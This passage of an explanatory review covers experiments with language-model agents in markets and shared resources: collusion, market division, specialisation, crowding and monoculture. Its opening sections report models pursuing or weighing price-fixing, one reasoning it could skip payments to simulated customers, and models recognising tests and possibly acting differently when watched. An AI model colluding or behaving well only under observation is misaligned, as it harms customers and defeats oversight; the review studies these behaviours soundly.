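Trade prices were lower with the overseer, but sellers then had both a limit on what they could write and a warning about their licences, so the lower prices may have come from the licence warning. When sellers also had the CEO's warning, the overseer made almost no difference to prices.

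### Is it just the instruction to make money?

The Arena's prompt makes collusion an obvious option because it rewards only the final balance and the agents can write to each other freely. But models responded differently to the same incentive. GPT-5.5 turned down every invitation to collude in its games with Fable 5 and still finished ahead of it. Opus 5.5 rejected the kind of deal that Opus 5 had pursued in every game. An instruction to maximise profit can't explain the collusion on its own. A model's training also affects which ways of making money it will consider.

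The wording of the goal still affects prices. In the auction, the CEO's warning raised the average trade price from $90.52 to $96.26, and the confidence intervals for those prices don't overlap. The warning also said that management was tracking the average price of completed trades. That gave each seller a reason to hold out for a high price even if it expected no help from the others, so the increase doesn't measure collusion alone. One seller under this pressure noted that "seller discipline continues, with no trades occurring".

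Models may also behave differently because they detect that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same game considered a deal that could pass as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. A later version, Fable 5.2, recognised the single-player test and recalled details from a paper about it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Fable 5.2 suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were test questions.

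That awareness could lead a model to collude because it thinks nobody will suffer, or to refuse because it expects someone to grade its conduct. Opus 4.8 turned down one deal as "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". A model that refuses because it fears a penalty may accept the same deal in a market where it expects nobody to check.

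## When do competing agents divide a market or a set of tasks?

Rivals can avoid competing by selling different things, even if they never communicate. This can help customers if each firm makes what it can produce most cheaply, because the same goods then cost less to make. But if each firm also stays out of the other's market so that both can charge more, customers pay higher prices. Agents in experiments have divided both markets and work, but it takes some care to tell why they did so.

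### Two firms and two goods

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, put language models in charge of two firms that can each make two goods, A and B. The firms choose quantities, and the market then sets the price, an arrangement known as *Cournot competition*. Each good sells at

price = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the total amount of that good from both firms. Firm 1 pays 40 to make a unit of A and 50 to make a unit of B. Firm 2's costs are the other way round. Neither firm can make more than 100 units a round in total.

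Suppose each firm picks its most profitable quantities given the other's. At this Nash equilibrium, each makes 46.67 units of its cheaper good and 26.67 of its dearer one. Both goods sell at 63.33, and each firm earns

46.67 × (63.33 − 40) + 26.67 × (63.33 − 50) ≈ 1,444.

If each firm makes only the good it can produce more cheaply, it has a monopoly on that good. Its most profitable output is 60 units, which sell at 70 each. At a profit of 30 per unit, it earns 60 × 30 = 1,800.

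Either firm could do better still for one round by going back into the other's market. If it adds 20 units to the 60 already on sale, the price falls from 70 to 60 and it earns an extra 20 × (60 − 50) = 200. The invaded firm loses 600. If both then return to competing in both goods for ever, the formula for the price war gives

δ ≥ (2,000 − 1,800)/(2,000 − 1,444) = 0.36.

Even moderately patient firms can therefore sustain the division, but only with the threat of retaliation, because the cost difference is too small to keep them apart by itself. Without that threat, a firm would stay out of its rival's market only if making the rival's good cost it at least 70 a unit, the price the rival charges as a monopolist.

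### What the models did

Each game lasted 50 rounds, but the models weren't told this or how many competitors they had. They saw up to 30 rounds of prices, market shares and their own quantities and profits. They could leave notes for themselves but could not send messages.

In all ten games with GPT-4o, the firms almost immediately specialised more than they would have at the Nash equilibrium. In eight of the games, each firm settled on roughly 80 units of its cheaper good and 5 of the other.

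The firms rarely tried other amounts after that. In one game, though, one firm learned to limit its output as a monopolist would, while the other kept overproducing.

The amount each firm makes of its own good matters a great deal to customers. Their gain is the *consumer surplus*, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they did pay. With this price formula it equals Q²/4 for each good:

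| Outcome | Units per firm, cheaper and dearer good | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus per good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition in both goods | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.33 | 1,444 | 1,344 |
| Division, monopoly output | 60 and 0 | 70.00 | 1,800 | 900 |
| Typical GPT-4o game | 80 and 5 | 57.50 | 1,438 | 1,806 |
| Division, full capacity | 100 and 0 | 50.00 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

The typical GPT-4o market was almost completely divided, yet its customers paid less than they would have under competition. The firms overproduced instead of restricting output to keep prices high. Each could have earned about 250 more per round by cutting its main output from 80 to 57.5, even if its rival changed nothing. Lin and colleagues note the overproduction and suggest that prompts encouraging more exploration could help the models exploit their market power.

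Overproduction also made the division easier to sustain, because neither firm needed to threaten the other to keep it out. With 80 units of a good already on the market, a rival could earn at most 50 a round by selling it, and it was already earning 37.50 by selling 5 units.

### Efficient or collusive?

The rows of the table that are best and worst for customers both show complete specialisation, so the degree of specialisation can't show whether a division harms customers. Even so, several published measures rely on it.

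The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of a firm's output across goods, divided by its average output per good. With two goods, it runs from 0 when a firm makes equal amounts of both to 1 when it makes only one. The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares for one good. With two firms, it runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a monopoly.

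Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They sorted runs into tiers of collusion by how far the two measures exceeded their Nash equilibrium values. Half of the 90 runs without any rule against collusion were in the most severe tier. Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

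Comparing with the Nash equilibrium is a sensible correction, because competing firms would also favor their cheaper good, and the coefficient of variation at that equilibrium is already 0.27. But neither measure includes price or total output. GPT-4o's split of 80 and 5 has a coefficient of 0.88, which would put it in the most severe tier even though customers gained from it.

The profits in the replication raise the same doubt. The two firms' combined profit averaged 79,829 per run, which firms competing in both goods would earn in about 28 rounds. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the original experiment, the supposedly colluding firms made only about 55% of what they would have earned by competing in both goods.

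The measures can also fail to detect firms limiting output to keep prices high. If both goods cost both firms 50 per unit, each firm can earn 1,250 a round when each makes 50 units of a different good or 25 units of both. Customers pay 75 per unit either way, compared with 66.67 under competition. But an even split would give a coefficient near zero, which would make the market look competitive. GPT-4o firms with equal costs split both goods roughly evenly, and their total output occasionally approached the monopoly level.

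Nearly equal costs would better test the firms' motive for dividing a market. If the costs were 49 and 50, competing firms would make almost the same amount of each good, with a coefficient of 0.03. Specialising would save only 1 per unit, so efficiency could hardly explain a complete division. Division would also be harder to sustain, because a firm that started making its rival's good would gain about 300 for one round, and the threshold for δ would rise to 0.64. Lin and colleagues used only costs of 40 and 50, so their games can't provide this test. The division they found could reflect restraint or a crude habit of making whatever is cheapest. The habit seems at least as likely, since GPT-4o was overproducing at the same time.

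Prices and total output show whether customers lose. To test whether a threat of retaliation maintains the division, researchers could adapt the forced price cuts that Tran and Yu used by making one firm sell 20 units of its rival's good and watching how the rival responds. A rival maximizing only its current-round profit would cut its own output from 60 to 50, because the price has fallen. If it produced more instead, it would be giving up current profit to hurt the other firm.

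The distinction also matters legally. The FTC, a US competition regulator, describes plain agreements between competitors to divide territories or customers as "almost always illegal". The firms in these experiments made no agreement, and some may simply have been producing what they were good at.

### Can competition turn identical agents into specialists?

The two firms had different costs from the start. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, asks whether competition alone will make initially identical programs specialise. In Li's algorithm, NichePopulation, eight learners forecast real data from six domains, including weather, city traffic and cryptocurrency prices. Each domain has four or six conditions, such as clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather, and five forecasting methods that suit some conditions better than others.

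Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws a condition, such as a rainy day.
2. Every learner picks a method, favoring those it believes work well in that condition.
3. The learner with the highest score wins the round.
4. The winner raises its estimate of the method it used and its *affinity* for that condition. The other seven learn nothing.

A learner's affinities add up to 1 and mostly reflect the conditions in which it has won recently. Li can also add a *niche bonus*, which raises a learner's score in the condition where its affinity is highest.

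The specialisation index measures how concentrated these affinities are. If a learner's affinity for condition r is αᵣ and there are R conditions, the index is

1 − H/log R, where H = −Σ αᵣ log αᵣ.

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the affinities are spread. The index is 0 for a learner with equal affinity for every condition and 1 for a learner with affinity for only one. A learner with an affinity of 0.82 for one of four conditions and 0.06 for each of the others scores 0.52.

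After 500 rounds, the index averaged 0.75 across the six domains with the standard bonus and 0.33 without it, compared with 0.13 when learners picked their methods at random. Li states that the index stayed above 0.30 in every domain without the bonus, but its reported values were 0.26 for solar radiation and 0.29 for traffic, still about two to three times the random scores.

#### Is competition enough?

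Removing the bonus eliminates about two-thirds of the specialisation above the random level, although Li concludes that competition alone is sufficient and that the bonus only speeds up specialisation. The remaining third or so may be due more to the fourth step than to competition itself.

When only winners learn, early luck tends to lead to separate specialities. Suppose two learners use the same good method to make forecasts on a rainy day, and one wins by luck. The winner learns that the method works in rain. The loser learns nothing, even though its forecast was almost as good, so it is more likely to choose a poor method on the next rainy day. The winner's small lead grows, and the loser needs a lucky win in some other condition to develop its own speciality.

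A proper control would keep the contest but let every learner update its beliefs from its own forecasts. All eight might then find the best method for every condition, in which case winning would depend only on luck. Li didn't run this control. Li lists other ways of rewarding winners as future work and expects softer competition to weaken specialisation.

Li compares NichePopulation with three standard methods for training several agents together, which averaged about 0.17. But these methods differ from it in many ways besides the winner-only rule. Two of the three also have identical scores to three decimal places in all four domains shown, which is surprising for different algorithms.

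The experiment does support the narrower claim that competition can create specialists when agents learn only by winning. Some markets have this feature. If firms can learn what hospitals need only by selling to them, a firm that wins hospital contracts can build an advantage that losing bidders never get.

#### An error in the proof

Li also offers a proof, modeled on the ecological principle of competitive exclusion, that two learners with identical affinities can't be part of a Nash equilibrium when learners outnumber conditions. If k learners specialise in a condition worth V, each has an expected payoff of V/k. Li argues that one of them could always gain by moving to a less crowded condition, and puts its payoff there at V/(k′ − 1), where k′ is the number of learners already in that condition.

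The newcomer adds to that number, so its payoff should be V/(k′ + 1). If eight learners are spread over four conditions worth 60 each, with two learners in each condition, every learner has an expected payoff of 30. A learner that moves would become the third in its new condition and get 20, not the 60 that Li's formula gives. No learner gains by moving, so the pairs of identical learners are in equilibrium after all.

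With the sign corrected, a learner gains by leaving only if its condition has at least two more learners than another of equal value. Crowded learners still have a reason to spread out, but not to the point where each has a niche to itself. The argument also relies on learners being able to decide to specialise, but in the algorithm all eight compete in every round and can't choose their conditions.

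#### What the index leaves out

The index measures how focused each learner is, not whether learners focus on different things. Eight rain specialists would score as high as a population that covered every kind of weather. All eight are unlikely to specialize in rain in this set-up, because one learner has to win each sunny round and its affinity then shifts toward sun. In another setting, the average could be high even if many learners shared the same specialty.

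Specialisation also improved the forecasts, with the mixed populations doing 26.5% better on average than populations in which every learner used the single best method. But one learner that switched methods with the weather might do just as well, and Li acknowledges that the study didn't test this. Dividing the work is most useful when no single agent can do all of it well.

### Dividing up work

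Anthropic found that copies of the same language model sometimes specialise, even though language models are generalists. It gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

With Claude Mythos Preview, this group found 266 flaws, while separate agents assigned to fixed parts of the code found 21. The group also processed about four times as much text (27 million tokens compared with 6.5 million), and roughly half its flaws were outside the core directories that the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. The experiment therefore can't show that specialising made the agents more efficient. They may have gained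 mainly from being free to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

These agents shared a goal, and one agent's mistake didn't spoil another's work. In another experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game together for 12 hours. Here agents could interfere with each other's work by changing the same files. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few made it into the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

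Groups using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because the agents stayed out of each other's files. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Nobody had assigned this division. In some versions the prompt specified teams or put one agent in charge as CEO, but that made little difference.

Working in separate files reduced conflict but didn't produce a good game. Every group's game ran too fast for people to play and had baffling controls. Separation also wasn't the only way to avoid conflict, since agents using Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Perhaps agents divide the work when they aren't yet good at working together.

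A group can also score well without dividing the work. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes two trained language models that did well at *Overcooked*, a cooking game often used to test cooperation. Each agent still delivered dishes when the researchers ran it alone in the same kitchen, so each had learned the whole job. In a different kitchen, neither agent could deliver any dishes alone.

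The same study found a clear division of roles in *Cleanup*, a game in which apples grow only if agents keep a river clean. Of seven agents trained without role labels, three ate 57–60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one barely moved. This division is efficient for the group, but it differs from one between rival firms, where both sides profit. A cleaner that cared only about its own apples would do better to start eating and let the others clean.

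Roles can persist even when no agent is better suited to them than another. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports that the division of labor in a simulated society of language models became almost fixed without a central coordinator. Its measure of lock-in reached 0.972 when agents had equal skills and, somewhat sooner, 0.985 when they had complementary skills. Lin and colleagues' firms, by contrast, mostly didn't divide the market when their costs were equal. The difference may arise because coworkers who keep the same roles don't have to coordinate again, while firms with equal costs gain nothing extra by specialising.

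### Niches that rivals can copy or buy

A niche lasts only if rivals can't easily take it over. *CompeteAI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with language models, shows how quickly one can disappear. Two GPT-4 agents each ran a restaurant in a simulated town for 15 days, with fifty other GPT-4 agents as customers. The managers could change their menus, chefs and advertisements, and every day they saw their rival's menu, customer numbers and reviews.

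In every run, the restaurants tried to stand out and also copied each other. In one run, a restaurant attracted health-conscious customers on day 2 with dishes made from local ingredients. Its rival had similar dishes by day 4 and added a "fusion bowl" on day 5, and soon the first restaurant had one too. Each advantage was temporary, but new dishes kept the similarity between the two menus at about 36% across the runs.

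Often one restaurant took most of the market instead. In six of the nine runs where customers chose individually, one restaurant held more than 80% of them from day 5 to the end. A restaurant with more customers got more reviews, which helped it improve and drew in still more customers. One restaurant held that large a share in only one of six runs where families, couples and colleagues chose together, perhaps because groups were more willing to try something new. With so few runs, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

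Lin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which firms set prices for two products and could invest to lower production costs. Each firm started with $8,500. For $10,000 it could reduce a product's unit cost from $100 to $80, and for another $10,000 to $50. In the prompt, the researchers told the firms in capital letters that they didn't need to sell both products, and advised them that if they couldn't match a competitor's price on one, they should focus on the other.

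Despite that advice, the firms specialised in different products in only two of ten runs. In one run, both charged the same high price for each product. In the other seven, one firm pulled so far ahead that it could invest in both products and take over both markets. Here, a firm could use profits from one product to pay for an advantage in the other, whereas in the quantity game neither firm could buy the other's cost advantage.

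## Why do agents crowd onto the same choice instead of spreading out?

The firms and restaurants in those experiments could see what a rival had done and respond to it. Agents that share a road or a computing cluster often have to choose at the same moment, and each wants to be where the others aren't. The same reasoning can't work for all of them, because if they all use it to predict which road will be empty, they will all take that road.

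The economist W. Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994 using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. As *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) retells it, an evening there is pleasant unless the bar is crowded, for example with more than 60% of the people who might come. Everyone knows the past attendance and decides independently whether to go. If they all predict a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded.

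In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced the *minority game*. An odd number of players each pick one of two sides, and the players on the less popular side win.

### How much crowding would chance produce?

Suppose several agents share a resource that can serve only some of them at once. In each round, every agent either asks for a slot or holds back. An *overload* is a round in which more agents ask than the resource can serve. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) compares language models with agents that ask at random, at a rate that makes average demand equal capacity.

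When three agents compete for one slot, each random agent asks for it with probability 1/3. Nobody asks in (2/3)³ = 8/27 of rounds, and exactly one agent asks in 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. In the remaining 7/27, or 25.9%, two or more agents ask and overload the slot.

Agents can do worse than this by asking too often or by asking at the same time. If N agents each ask with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of total demand is

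Np(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

If 100 agents share 50 slots and each independently requests a slot half the time, the standard deviation of demand is 5, so demand rarely exceeds 60. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two agents' choices raises the standard deviation to 16.5, and demand then often exceeds 60 even though the average is still 50.

### Do more capable models crowd more?

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments with groups of three or four agents, most of them language models. These agents saw recent attendance and their own results, but couldn't communicate and didn't know that the other players were language models. In groups of four with two slots, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

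That benchmark is demanding, because the scoring didn't reward agents for preventing overloads. An agent scored +1 for asking when there was room, +1 for holding back when there wasn't, and −1 otherwise. At the Nash equilibrium in which all four agents randomise in the same way, each asks about 65% of the time and 57% of rounds are overloads. Self-interest alone could explain the smaller models' result, which was close to that level, but the larger models did clearly worse.

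Mori and Johnson warn that differences between the runs in the agents' personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness could account for part of the gap between larger and smaller models. Personality had a much larger effect than size. With three agents and one slot, large models caused overloads in 25% of rounds when told to be cautious, 81% when told to follow trends and 89% when told to be optimistic.

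The published figures also contradict each other, unless they come from different runs. At least three of the four agents must ask to cause an overload, so a rate of 72.5% means the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-player, large-model runs in a cluster of 42 agents that averaged only 21%.

Mori and Johnson suspect that similar reasoning makes the agents ask at the same time. But the optimists' choices were barely correlated, and they caused overloads mainly by asking too often. If three agents each ask independently 80% of the time, they overload a single slot in about 90% of rounds.

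#### The half-capacity rule

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) tested seven agents built on small, old models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Each model read a list of recent demand figures and predicted the next one, and separate code turned the prediction into a probability of asking. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At the simplest level, agents asked at random, at a rate matched to capacity. Higher levels added learning from results, different underlying models, and groups of like-minded agents that influenced each other.

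When there were slots for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest agents produced the fewest overloads, and identical agents that learned produced the most. With slots for more than half, agents at the most sophisticated levels almost eliminated overloads. Johnson concludes that a designer can tell from the ratio of slots to agents whether sophistication will help.

There may be a simpler explanation. When slots were plentiful, average demand at the most sophisticated level stayed at around three or four agents instead of rising to fill them. Seven agents that tossed fair coins would ask about as often, and they produce the same crossover:

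| Slots for seven agents | Overloads if agents ask at a rate matched to capacity | Overloads if agents toss fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

Johnson's most sophisticated agents overloaded a single slot in 91.5% of rounds, close to the 94% for agents that decide by flipping a fair coin. The crossover may therefore come from agents requesting a slot about half the time, which causes overloads when slots are scarce and leaves some unused when they are plentiful. The simplest agents also had an advantage because Johnson set their request rate to match capacity.

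The single slot was almost always overloaded, and holding back during an overload counted as a win. Some agents won 84% of rounds, but most of those wins didn't give them the slot.

### Why do copies find it hard to differ?

An agent that picks at random from n options has a 1/n chance of matching another agent, whatever the other does. Two agents that each name a random month agree about 8% of the time. Two copies of an agent that always gives the same answer to the same question will agree every time.

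Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested where real models fall between these extremes. They asked 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a color. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching another participant, or for giving a different answer. The table shows how often two participants agreed:

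| | People | Copies of the same model | Pairs drawn from all the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models shifted their choices in the direction the rewards favored and were much better than people at matching. When they had to differ, their written reasoning was mostly about choosing something obscure. That is a sensible plan, but copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way can choose the same one. Agreement ranged from 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for copies of Gemma 3 27B.

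The models crowded onto the same answers even though they could think of others. When they were asked to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement between copies fell from 26% to 12%. Making text generation more random also reduced agreement, but it made models worse at matching answers when that was the goal. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made it more likely to consider randomising, yet agreement fell by only two percentage points.

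Newer models may be better at choosing differently from their copies. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing a copy of themselves in one-round games without communication. They scored each result from −1 (worst possible) to 1 (best), with 0 for the Nash equilibrium. In games that required the two players to make different choices, several small open models scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

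It isn't clear how GPT-5.6 Luna's copies separated. The researchers queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, so the copies could have used those numbers to make different choices. But according to the paper's discussion, agents had no player number to break the tie. The researchers left the two strongest models out of the larger team games because of cost. In team games with three possible actions, nearly all the remaining models scored below the Nash equilibrium in nearly every type of game.

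Training copies together may not lead them to make different choices either. *The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, proves that programs which start out identical and learn by small adjustments stay identical in symmetric games that reward players for choosing differently from one another. Each program receives the same correction, so they all end up randomising in the same way. A small difference between the programs can lead them to different choices, but the paper also finds a threshold below which differences in design don't help.

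Agents can spread out when separate experiences lead them to act differently. Takata and colleagues placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The agents had no assigned goal, but each had its own position and memory and could talk to its neighbours. Attendance settled slightly above the threshold. Agents in the bar chose to stay put 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded, so some left while others remained. In one run, an agent repeatedly went outside to make room. The task was easier than a single simultaneous choice because the agents moved one step at a time and could detect the crowding.

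### When does a better model stop being an advantage?

If copies of the same model crowd together, a model that gives its first user an edge could become a handicap once many rivals adopt it. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) work out when this should happen in the minority game.

Suppose the weaker agents are slightly predictable. In a given situation, each picks one side, say A, with probability ½ + e. A stronger agent detects this lean and picks B with probability q. On average, each weaker agent adds 2e to A's lead over B, and each stronger agent takes away 2q − 1. If stronger agents make up a share f of the population, A's average lead per agent is

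2e(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

While this is positive, B tends to be the minority side and the stronger agents tend to win. It reaches zero when their share is

f* = 2e/(2e + 2q − 1).

With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the stronger agents lose their edge when they make up 0.2/0.8, or 25%, of the population. In a population of 100, the 75 weaker agents give A a lead of 15, and the 25 stronger ones cancel it. A more reliable model loses its edge at a smaller share, about 17% when q = 1.

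Beyond the threshold, the result depends on whether the stronger agents can split up. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1. In a very large population, if the stronger agents all keep following the same rule, their average result falls from a gain of 0.6 per round to a loss of 0.6, because they have made B the crowded side. If they split up so that B stayed just in the minority, they would still gain an average of 0.2 each per round when they made up 50% of the population.

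#### The pilot

Chong and colleagues tested this with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Agents saw the last three winning sides and their own recent results. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers measured the last 50. The table compares Pro's average payoff advantage over Flash-Lite with the two predictions:

| Pro agents, of 11 | Measured advantage | If all follow one rule | If they split as well as possible |
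|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

Pro's advantage disappeared at a share of about 13%, close to the 14% that the formula gives for these two models. The agreement could be luck, because with so little data the prediction could be anywhere from 7% to 25%. Each row comes from only two or three runs, and the advantage of a single Pro agent is smaller than its standard error of 0.13.

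The evidence that Pro agents acted alike is stronger than the evidence that they predicted the crowd. Pro went against Flash-Lite's lean in only 54% of cases. If six of 11 agents follow the same rule, they will tend to be the majority whichever side they choose, so they would lose even if the rule ignored the other agents.

A group of only Pro agents lost an average of 0.40 per agent per round, compared with 0.26 for a group of only Flash-Lite agents. Agents choosing by coin toss would have lost about 0.25. Even with a perfect split of five against six, the average loss is 0.09, because the losers always outnumber the winners.

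#### Why private random numbers didn't help

In theory, agents that act alike can avoid crowding by sometimes choosing at random. Chong and colleagues therefore gave each agent a private random number in every round, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between Pro agents' choices fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but barely changed when there were three. Pro didn't regain a clear advantage in any of these groups, and when there was only one Pro agent, its advantage of 0.11 became a disadvantage of 0.04.

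The right amount of randomness depends on how many agents share the model, which an agent in this experiment didn't know. With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, stronger agents should replace just over 22% of their choices with coin tosses when 30% of agents share the model, 67% when half do, and 96% when 90% do. A single agent has no copies to avoid, so tossing a coin only wastes its information.

The Pro agents also made little use of the numbers. The simplest rule was to pick A when the number was below one-half. Their choices matched this rule in 58% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, as we would expect if they followed the number about one time in six. The Flash-Lite agents also received numbers and became slightly less predictable, which left the Pro agents less to exploit. Giving numbers only to the Pro agents would be a cleaner test.

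### Correlated traders and flooded queues

Acting alike isn't always harmful. If a share is too cheap, traders who all buy it help to correct its price. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, therefore separate the part of each trade that responds to a wrong price from the rest. If the rest has variance σ² for each of N traders and an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of their average is

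(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join. In tests, the variance was 0.021 for one model and couldn't fall below about 0.010 however many models traded.

Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios to see which ones acted alike. Pairs of models with better scores on general tests acted more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. This suggests buying capable models from different companies may not provide much diversity. But each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent evidence. Also, only about three pairs shared a provider.

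The finding is compatible with Ballestero and colleagues' result that pairs of different models agree less than pairs of copies. Ross and colleagues compared different models, so their test doesn't show how much replacing a copy with another model reduces agreement.

In a simulated market, language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more language models took part, the closer prices stayed to the asset's true value. But when every model was told in commentary that the stated value was 25–30% too high, a market of only language models had pricing errors five to seven times as large as a market of only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

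The commentary told the models to trade on a lower estimate, and the random traders didn't read it. The experiment therefore shows the danger of shared bad advice, which could mislead even models that have little else in common.

Anthropic found the same tendency to act alike in ordinary work. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, where agents had to create something impressive, more than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws realistic images by simulating light. Although the agents could talk to each other, they chose similar projects and ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

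The most wasteful case involved a shared job queue with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, which is more than 20,000 requests per accepted job. The agents' similarity may have made the flood of requests more sudden, but it probably wasn't the only cause. An agent that sends requests more often than its rivals has a better chance of getting a place, so even very different agents could have flooded a queue with no scheduler to limit them.

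### Can competition reward being different?

People who deploy agents can also respond to crowding, for example by changing a prompt or switching models. Raghavan (2024) argues in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* that markets which reward novelty will push them to do so. He uses the word game Scattergories, where players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter. They score only if nobody else gives the same answer, so a player who sees a rival using ChatGPT has a reason to use something else.

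In the main model, many producers use the same AI tool. Each can make the tool's output more or less varied, but can't change how the tool ranks answers. Producers who make the same thing earn less from it.

Suppose two producers choose between products worth 3 and 2, and split the value equally if they make the same one. Let p be the probability that each makes the more valuable product. That product earns a producer 3(1 − p/2) on average, and the other earns 2(1 − (1 − p)/2), or 1 + p. At the Nash equilibrium these average earnings are equal, which gives p = 4/5. Competition adds variety here because a producer without a rival would always make the more valuable product.

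The equilibrium is still less varied than would be best for the two producers together:

| Strategy | Average total value, of 5 possible |
|---|---|
| Both always make the more valuable product | 3.0 |
| Equilibrium: each makes it 4/5 of the time | 3.6 |
| Best shared random strategy: each makes it 3/5 of the time | 3.8 |
| Each makes a different product | 5.0 |

The last row shows the kind of division described earlier in the 60–40 market, and neither producer would want to leave it. They reach it only by luck here because nothing determines which of them should make which product.

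Raghavan proves that adding producers or increasing the penalty for overlap increases variety, but never beyond the social optimum. As the number of producers grows, the equilibrium here approaches a 60/40 split, while the optimum approaches an even split. He also had language models play Scattergories and found that the best model depended on how strong the competition was. A model with less impressive answers can keep some users if its answers differ from its competitors'.

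This doesn't mean the agents themselves will learn to differ. In Raghavan's theory, producers find the most profitable level of variety, but the models Ballestero and colleagues tested had only one attempt, so they couldn't learn from failure. Users may also struggle to get enough variety from one tool, since copies of a model in that experiment agreed more often than people did, even at the most random settings. Switching models seems more promising, provided rivals don't all switch to the same one. Raghavan's theory also covers only markets where overlap reduces earnings.

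*The Clone Game* examines cases where acting alike does not lower the agents' payoffs in the game. Suppose two agents earn the most when they always make the same choice. Neither could have done better with another choice, so their regret is zero, but an attacker who finds a way to exploit that choice in one agent can use it against the other. If an attack works only against a particular action, its chance of also working on the second agent equals the rate at which the agents choose the same action, which the paper calls *collision*. Tests of how well each agent performs alone would not reveal this risk.

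The paper proposes a learning method called Ecological Mirror Descent, which gives agents a private niche each and a bonus for actions that are rare in the population. Across six simple games, agents using this method still chose the same action 43.0% of the time, down from 56.9% with a standard learning method called Hedge. The success rate of attacks fell from 61.3% to 47.2%, and the agents' total payoff was 94% of what they had earned with Hedge.

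## What starts an arms race between agents, and where does it lead?

Agents that compete for the same thing may also keep trying to outdo each other. In the contest model, rivals could compete only by spending more, and their spending settled at a fixed level. When agents can also discover new ways to win, the competition may never settle, because each discovery changes what the other side has to do to win.

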